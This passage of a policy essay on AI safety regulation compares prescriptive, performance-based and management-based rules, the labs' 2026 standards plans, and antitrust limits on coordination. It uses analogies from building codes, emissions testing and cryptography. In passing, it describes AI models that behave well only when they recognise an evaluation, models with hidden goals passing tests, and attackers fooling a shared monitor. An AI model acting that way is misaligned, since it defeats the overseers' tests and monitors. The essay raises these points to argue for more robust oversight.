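| Prescriptive | "Remove the listed kinds of virology papers from the training data and run the approved filter on every conversation." | Everything the rule doesn't mention | Whether the lab took these steps | The filter has a gap, and every lab has the same filter |
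| Performance-based | "With the model's help, no more than 10% of novices may pass a test of planning such an attack." | Any method that gets the result | How much the model really helps | The test misses the danger, or the model behaves differently in the test |
| Management-based | "Identify how your model could help an attacker, choose safeguards, show why they are enough, and keep to your plan." | The safeguards and, within limits, the target | Whether the plan is sound and the lab follows it | The plan is lenient, or nobody outside the lab can judge it |

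A prescriptive rule, which requires every lab to use an approved filter, is the easiest kind to enforce, and a careless lab can't argue its way out of complying. Labs could usually add a second filter of their own, so the rule need not eliminate variety. But they have to fund and staff the approved filter first, and a lab that invents a better one must still run the old one until the regulator amends the rule.

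A performance-based rule lets labs choose their own methods, but someone has to measure the results. If 5% of novices pass a test using only a search engine, a tester needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% among those who also use the model. The lab may have a new model by the time the tester finishes. Rare failures are even harder to measure. To be 95% confident that a filter lets through fewer than one dangerous request in 100,000, a tester must try about 300,000 of them without a failure. That result would still not cover requests unlike the ones tried, which attackers look for.

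A performance-based rule also applies to each lab separately, so it limits each lab's probability of failure but not the correlation between failures. As in the bank regulator's dilemma, labs that always failed together could comply as easily as labs that failed independently.

Under the management-based rule, two labs could define unacceptable help differently, choose unrelated safeguards and both comply. The regulator then needs people who can recognize a bad plan even when it is well written. Few people can do that for frontier models, and many of them work for the labs or know people who do.

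### Theory and record

Coglianese and Lazer think prescriptive rules suit industries whose firms are similar, as long as the regulator knows what works. They think performance-based rules suit industries whose results the regulator can measure at a reasonable cost. They recommend management-based rules where firms differ and results are hard to measure.

Frontier labs fit this scheme awkwardly. They are few and train their models in similar ways, which would be a reason to prescribe methods, but nobody knows which method will keep much more capable models safe. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum nevertheless favour management-based rules for AI, because it has so many uses and changes so quickly. They argue that a guardrail works where the designer knows the course of the road, while a leash lets a dog explore with somebody holding the other end. For frontier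 labs, not knowing which methods work seems a better reason for management-based rules than the variety of uses.

Management-based rules have some record of success. Lori Bennear studied American states that required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), she found that factories under these laws cut their releases by roughly 30% relative to others, although many of the laws did not require them to carry out the plans. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because factories had made the cheap improvements first. Unlike a factory, which can weigh its chemicals, an AI lab has no similar way to check whether its plan is working.

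*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) uses Volkswagen as its main example of what can go wrong with performance-based rules. Regulators limited the pollution from diesel cars and let manufacturers choose the technology. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the official test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises an evaluation would pass in the same way, but its developer, unlike Volkswagen, might not know.

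### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code. Exterior walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and cladding generally had to last at least 15 years. Builders could choose how to meet these requirements.

Many of them built much the same kind of house, in a Mediterranean style with little or no roof overhang and smooth, plastered cladding fixed straight onto the timber frame. From the mid-1990s, technical standards also allowed frames of untreated pine, which rots quickly once wet. Water got in through small cracks and badly sealed windows, and it could not drain away because there was no gap behind the cladding.

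Inspectors had to approve a house when it was finished, but it would take up to 15 years to find out whether the wall met the code. They therefore relied on drawings, manufacturers' assurances and their own judgement. Private certifiers competed with local councils for the work, so a strict certifier risked losing customers. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May put much of the blame on weak accountability, because the reform had given builders and inspectors more discretion without making them answer properly for the results.

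Builders had been repeating the design for years by the time an official inquiry reported in 2002. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion. The government brought back treated timber, tightened inspection and began licensing builders.

The wording of the code was only part of the cause. A technical standard that builders followed like a recipe permitted untreated pine, so one of the shared weaknesses spread through a prescriptive rule. Labs face a similar delay in discovering defects. If a training method gives models a defect that takes two years to appear, and labs release a new generation every few months, several generations may have it before anyone knows.

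### Why labs may copy one another anyway

The New Zealand builders were free to choose their methods and still ended up building the same kind of wall. Labs could converge in the same way, because the easiest way to satisfy an assessor is usually to repeat what satisfied the last one. Suppose a familiar method has a 95% chance of passing an assessment the first time, an equally safe but unfamiliar one has a 60% chance, and a failure delays release by three months. The expected delay is about five days for the familiar method and five weeks for the unfamiliar one. A lab racing its competitors would need a strong reason to accept the extra month.

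Some rules let companies win approval by copying existing products. In the United States, a company can bring many medical devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the approval of one metal hip implant back through 95 earlier devices, some of which had performed poorly in patients. The manufacturer had recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

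The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has a milder version of this route. It normally requires outside evaluators to test the most capable models, but a lab can skip this if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. One condition is that the lab knows of no difference in design or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. The exemption spares evaluators from repeating work on a nearly identical model, but it also means a lab has less to prove if it keeps its old safeguards than if it replaces them.

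A common measure can also produce uniformity, because labs will adjust their training until they score well on it. A shared release test has the same effect on a smaller scale, since it lacks the legal or commercial force of a standard. Suppose regulators scored every lab on how often its model refuses dangerous biological questions. Training the model to refuse would raise the score directly. Removing the knowledge from its training data might work better against a determined attacker, yet raise the score less. Over a few model generations, most labs would probably use refusal training, even though no rule required it.

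### What the current rules fix

Most AI safety rules in force or due to take effect are management-based, meaning they require a lab to write a plan and report on it. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that emphasise transparency, public reporting, whistleblower protection and accountability. The labs' own policies, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, supply much of those plans' content. The table classifies the main texts.

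| Text | Status | Methods it fixes | Results it fixes | Plans and reports it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Outside evaluation in most cases; security measures, or others that meet the same goals | None; each lab sets its own limit of acceptable risk | A safety framework, a report on each model, incident reports |
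| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None for training or safeguards | None | A published framework that the lab must follow, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None for training or safeguards | None | Much as in SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company policy | Few; OpenAI selects safeguards case by case | Capability thresholds that OpenAI chose | Internal reports on capabilities and safeguards |

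The biological example shows how little these texts specify. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, sets its "High" threshold at a model that gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. This is only part of a performance standard, because OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful and whether its safeguards are sufficient. SB 53 requires a lab to follow the framework it has published, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Breaches of precise promises are easier to detect, so the law gives labs some reason to write vague ones.

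In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with a rule about results, which would have forbidden a lab to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this rule and brought the law close to California's.

Labs' safety plans can converge even when no rule fixes their content. Capability thresholds had become standard in labs' policies before any law required them. SB 53 adds some pressure to converge by requiring labs to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The EU code repeatedly refers to the state of the art. Both phrases will tend to steer labs towards the leading labs' practices, although the code's preamble also favours recognising new methods that prove equally safe or safer.

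California's legislature passed two bills on AI assessors in 2026. According to Lehane, SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules on auditors' registration, independence, transparency and accountability. Both were awaiting the governor's decision when OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September. Neither bill specifies how a lab must train a model. Their effect on the diversity of safety practices would depend largely on who qualifies as an assessor. If only two or three organisations did, they would assess every lab, while broader criteria could admit assessors from outside the established group.

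Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release and rely on independent organisations to verify safety. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require models to meet government standards and put government evaluators inside the companies. Officials could also require set levels of human oversight and limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow or the inputs it uses to develop models. The limits on inputs come closer to prescribing how labs develop models than anything in the state laws, while the limits on growth concern results.

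### The push for common standards in 2026

The labs' plan for an industry standards body began as a plan with the government. In July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input. It would be based on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that month that early design choices would determine whether such a body worked.

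The government version of the standards body stalled. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it, and a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to proceed without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies tentatively call their organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

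The labs' proposed authority only partly resembles FINRA. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The labs have not said what powers their authority would have over its members.

The authority's plans include supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, specifying how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certifying auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's original report. Common rules for incident reports would not change labs' methods, but the tests and the specifications for the commitments could make labs more alike. For example, a rule that every lab must monitor its agents would allow many kinds of monitor, but detailed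 instructions might allow only one.

The organisers have not settled whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some, and some of the working group doubt that it has enough resources. If the authority replaced other testers instead of adding to them, labs would lose some of the benefit of varied tests.

The candidates for science adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper behind modern RLHF. The organisers may not have approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano are both obvious choices on merit, but they belong to the small group that already shapes how labs train and test models, so their standards might miss the same problems that group misses.

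In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other, and for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, with the United States in the lead. Lehane's essay adds a duty to promptly notify, in writing, anyone whose protected systems a model breaks into during development or testing. None of these proposals would prescribe a training method, but developers could end up optimizing for the same measurements.

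OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that labs should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Safety cases are a management-based tool that allows unusual variety, because a lab can defend a method that nobody else uses. OpenAI's early guidelines also cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. If regulators turned such guidelines into a checklist, labs would find it harder to argue for an unusual method.

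By December OpenAI had moved closer to a performance standard. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its plan for a series of capability limits. Labs could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would concern monitorability. OpenAI also suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge whether a model has reached a limit. Everyone can measure perplexity in the same way, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. OpenAI did not specify the limits or how labs would pass the check, and those choices will determine how much labs can differ.

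Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough authority, commission independent assessments and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

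In December the six signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of its subsidiary xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the 31st. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

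These commitments prescribe an organisational structure and leave the engineering to each company. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. Companies can therefore use different methods, but they can also adopt controls that hardly do anything.

Critics doubt that companies can police themselves under either arrangement. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants strong legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. Liability would be the least prescriptive approach, since a lab would pay for the harm it caused regardless of the method it used. It works poorly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the lab or leave no one able to sue.

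Some people in the industry also fear that the planned authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who would have little say in its standards. Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. By then, the three founders would have written tests that suit the models they know, and those tests might not even work on a system as unusual as Scientist AI.

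### The floor and the leaders

Standards change the practices of the least careful developers more easily than those of the most careful. A voluntary body has to write rules its members will accept, and legislators often borrow from existing practices. The most careful labs had already published frontier safety policies, so SB 53's framework requirement required little change from them. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic already had METR staff working inside their companies, so the White House deadline for hiring an auditor may require more of a signatory without such an arrangement.

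Raising minimum safety standards is still very valuable under the any-failure condition, where one careless lab can account for most of the total risk. But a voluntary standard may not cover that lab, since a company that skips tests to save time can also decline to join. A law can cover it if the lab operates in a country where the law applies and regulators can tell a real safety plan from an imitation.

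Rules are harder to write for the leading developers' most advanced models. The dangers of these models are the newest, so there is seldom an agreed method to require or a trusted test on which to base a rule. This leaves the developers free to try different methods, or to try nothing. A minimum standard can also become a reason to do less. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under such a policy, a developer's safeguards depend partly on those of its least careful rival, so an enforceable minimum for that rival would help keep the leader's standards up too.

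## Which practices to share and which to vary

An enforceable minimum can cover some safety practices and leave others open, so somebody has to decide which belong in it. Labs face the same decision when they consider what to copy from one another. Four questions help:

- Does one lab's success protect everyone, or does one lab's failure harm everyone? If one test can find a defect and the lab can warn the others, it is worth having many different tests. If one failure is enough to cause disaster, the weakest lab matters most, and it usually gains by copying a better one.
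- Does anyone know the best method? If so, a lab that departs from it mostly adds risk. If not, labs that all choose the same method may never learn that another was better.
- Can people notice a failure and undo it? Regulators could ground the 737 MAX and wait for a repair. Labs have more to fear from sharing a defect that stays hidden or does permanent damage.
- Can an adversary exploit sameness? The adversary might be a hacker, or a model that has learned to recognise a common test.

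The table applies these questions to six practices. The entries are judgements, and some will change as labs learn more.

| Practice | One lab's success or failure | Best method known? | Can people notice and undo a failure? | Does sameness help an adversary? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | One report can protect every lab | Mostly | Usually | A little | Share |
| Evaluations | One discovery can protect every lab | No | Often not | Yes | Vary, with a small common set |
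| Security controls | One theft can harm everyone | Only the basics | Often not | Yes | Share the basics, vary the rest |
| Capability thresholds | One lenient lab can harm everyone | No | Only before release | A little | Share a minimum, vary the list of dangers |
| Monitoring | One missed action can harm everyone | No | Sometimes | Yes | Share the duty, vary the monitor |
| Post-training methods | Disputed | No | Often not | Yes | Share findings, vary with care |

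### Where the answers agree

Incident reports are the clearest case for sharing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. Companies can do that only if they learn how it happened. A common report form barely reduces the variety among labs, because it doesn't affect how they train or test their models. The main danger is a narrow definition of an incident, which could lead every lab to disregard the same warning, as FAA reviewers did near Washington. An open category for anything else that worried the staff would reduce that danger.

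All four answers support varying evaluations, provided that labs warn one another about what they find. The best argument for a common test is that it lets people compare labs, but a small set of common tests is enough for that. The testers could keep some questions secret so that labs can't train on them.

### Where the answers conflict

A thief who wants any frontier model will try the least secure lab, so every lab should have the proven basics, such as encrypted model files and strict limits on who can copy them. But if all the labs buy the same security product, a flaw in it exposes all of them, and nobody can recall a stolen model. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day. A standard can avoid much of this conflict by requiring a type of protection and letting each lab choose the product.

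The risk that one lab will set its capability thresholds too leniently is a reason to have a common level, but nobody knows what that level should be. Letting labs choose different levels for the same danger wouldn't add much useful variety, since some labs would just be more cautious than others. Labs would gain more by looking for different dangers. A common minimum is most useful for deciding when to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions in labs' policies for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. A lab that halts alone may lose ground to competitors with looser conditions.

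Monitoring is easier, because a rule can require every lab to monitor its agents but let each lab choose its monitor. Within a lab, the monitor is a second layer of protection, so it should differ from the model it watches, for instance by having a different base model or using evidence other than the model's written reasoning. It also helps if labs use different monitors, because an attacker who learns to fool one can't necessarily fool another.

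Post-training is the hardest practice to decide whether to share or vary. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, every lab should use the safest method, but nobody knows which method that is, and a model with hidden goals may pass its tests. The most defensible compromise is probably for labs to share evidence about each method freely and to try unusual methods on small models, or as additional safeguards, before depending on them.

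Competition for staff can work against this compromise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) describes publishing safety methods so that other companies can adopt them. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. This can bring good practice to a careless lab, but it spreads whatever recruits admire, including practices that labs would do better to vary.

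### Other reasons not to share

An early draft study of collaboration between AI labs, from 2024, used different criteria. It gave nine practices subjective ratings for ease of collaboration, benefit to safety and possible harm, after looking at how companies cooperate in aviation, energy, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity.

The study rated sharing as low-risk for risk assessments, outside audits, background checks, segregation of duties (so that no one person can release or leak a model) and red teaming (attacking one's own model to find faults). It rated sharing as higher-risk for evaluations and alignment techniques, because an evaluation may reveal a commercially useful ability to competitors and a better alignment technique may also make a model more capable. The study's text treats incident reporting as low-risk and cybersecurity as higher-risk, but its table of ratings reverses them.

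The study's other main concerns are legal. If several labs develop a safety practice together and it harms one lab's customers, all the labs might be liable, and regulators might also see the collaboration as anticompetitive. The study mentions that close collaboration could lead to groupthink, but its ratings don't account for correlated failure. It therefore rates audits as easy and safe to share, although a shared auditor can miss the same defect at every lab.

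Both approaches give labs a reason not to share evaluations too closely, though the reasons are unrelated. The approaches conflict more over incident reports, because a report that helps other labs find a fault may also reveal what the model can do. Labs can reduce this problem by describing how a safeguard failed without saying how they trained the model.

### A common minimum and an extra safeguard

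Labs can share some safeguards and add others of their own. Suppose five labs each have two safeguards, and each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing. A shared safeguard fails at every lab or at none, and all other failures are independent.

| Safeguards at each lab | At least one lab fails | All five labs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two shared | 1% | 1% |
| One shared, one of its own | 4.1% | One in a million |
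| Two shared, one of its own | 0.41% | One in ten million |

Replacing a shared safeguard with one the lab chooses helps under one condition and hurts under the other. Adding a third safeguard helps under both, though the lab has to pay for it. A lab should therefore add its own safeguard to the common minimum wherever it can afford both.

American drinking-water law works similarly. Federal limits apply everywhere, and states may set stricter ones. Amodei wants a federal AI law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). OpenAI (2026) says its safety framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. But nobody requires the additions to differ, so five labs could all add the same one.

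### Competing assessors

Several approved assessors could each examine labs by their own methods. Amodei cites banking as a precedent for putting evaluators inside AI companies, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But assessors who compete for a lab's business may do so by being lenient, as private building certifiers could in New Zealand.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested changes to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI assessors could work under similar rules,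 but there are few qualified ones, and many have similar backgrounds. Their findings would also be harder to recheck, because no instrument measures whether a model is safe.

### Variety first, then a standard and a reserve

Cryptographers have tested many different designs for years before choosing a standard. In 2016, the American standards agency NIST invited proposals for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. It accepted 69 for the first round, and the competing teams spent years trying to break one another's designs. In 2022, two researchers broke one of the surviving candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Few people depended on SIKE yet, so the discovery did little harm.

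NIST chose its main method for general encryption that year. In March 2025, it selected a second, HQC, as a backup that relies on different mathematics. If somebody breaks the main method, users won't have to start looking for a replacement.

Alignment researchers would struggle to copy NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition. A cryptographer can prove that an algorithm is insecure by breaking it, but a training method that teaches a model to hide its goals may appear to have worked. The competition also took more than eight years from the call for proposals to the choice of a backup algorithm, and AI labs may not have that long.

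A reserve alignment method would also be harder to switch to. Dung and Mai give the example of POST agents, proposed AI systems designed not to resist shutdown. Some alternatives don't fit the usual sequence, in which a model gains most of its abilities in pretraining and is aligned afterwards. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI needs a new architecture and new training methods. Replacing RLHF with one of these could mean retraining a model almost from scratch. A useful reserve method would therefore need staff who had already used it on a fairly large model.

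### Public money for unpopular methods

Labs have little reason to pay for reserves that their competitors could use for free, but governments can pay for them. Canada and Germany already fund part of the work on Scientist AI. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund that invited proposals from fields such as economics, complexity theory and cognitive science.

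An older precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American companies tax credits and exclusive sales rights for drugs that treat rare diseases. Companies had brought only about ten such drugs to market in the previous decade and have since brought out hundreds. But a drug company could sell what it developed, while a publicly funded alignment method protects nobody until a lab adopts it. Research funding would be more useful if it also paid for a trial on a frontier lab's model.

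### Staggered release

If labs share a method, they can at least stagger the release of models trained with it. One lab would release its model first, perhaps to a few customers, and the others would wait to see what went wrong. Suppose a shared defect has a 20% chance of showing up in each month after release. The other labs would have about an even chance of learning about it before their own release if they waited three months, and a 93% chance if they waited a year.

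Individual labs already release some models in stages. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how Anthropic first gave a preview of its Mythos model to trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a similar way at the US government's request.

Competing labs rarely leave a long gap between releases. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The other labs would also learn less from the first lab's experience if they had trained their own models differently. Staggering releases won't have helped at all if the first one causes an irreversible catastrophe. Labs that agreed to wait for one another could also be breaking the law.

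### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. An agreement to delay new models could look like an agreement to limit output.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines whether a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett would be lawful. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop work on it, other developers would stop work on similar models, and all would resume once they met defined safety thresholds. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop. A formal agreement between the labs is the riskiest version. Separate contracts with one auditor who runs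 the tests and triggers the pauses are easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

The legally safer version depends on one auditor, whose blind spots would then affect every lab. Labs therefore have a legal reason to centralise testing, even though it is among the practices that benefit most from variety.

Safety may not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public as an attack on the law's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risks are catastrophic, but a lab's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

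In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. It cites Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

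Legal caution also affects information sharing, which is usually easier to defend. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the forum and its members' lawyers spent a year defining what the companies could tell one another. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to help detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But the forum's director testified that members had not discussed how to counter the copying because of antitrust concerns. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only public ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit such work on unreleased models, where a warning could be most useful.

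A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to address listed dangers, such as loss of human control over AI or AI help with weapons. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those dangers, and notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. In 2015, Congress passed similar protection for sharing cybersecurity information. The Just Security article supports the bill. Its authors developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

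Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and several preferred agency guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The reply in Just Security is that guidance can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the AI companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

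Labs don't need an antitrust exemption to adopt different practices, as long as each decides independently. An agreement to divide alignment methods between them might be harder to defend, since competitors would be deciding together what each would develop. A government could get much the same variety by funding separate teams to try different methods, without an agreement between labs.
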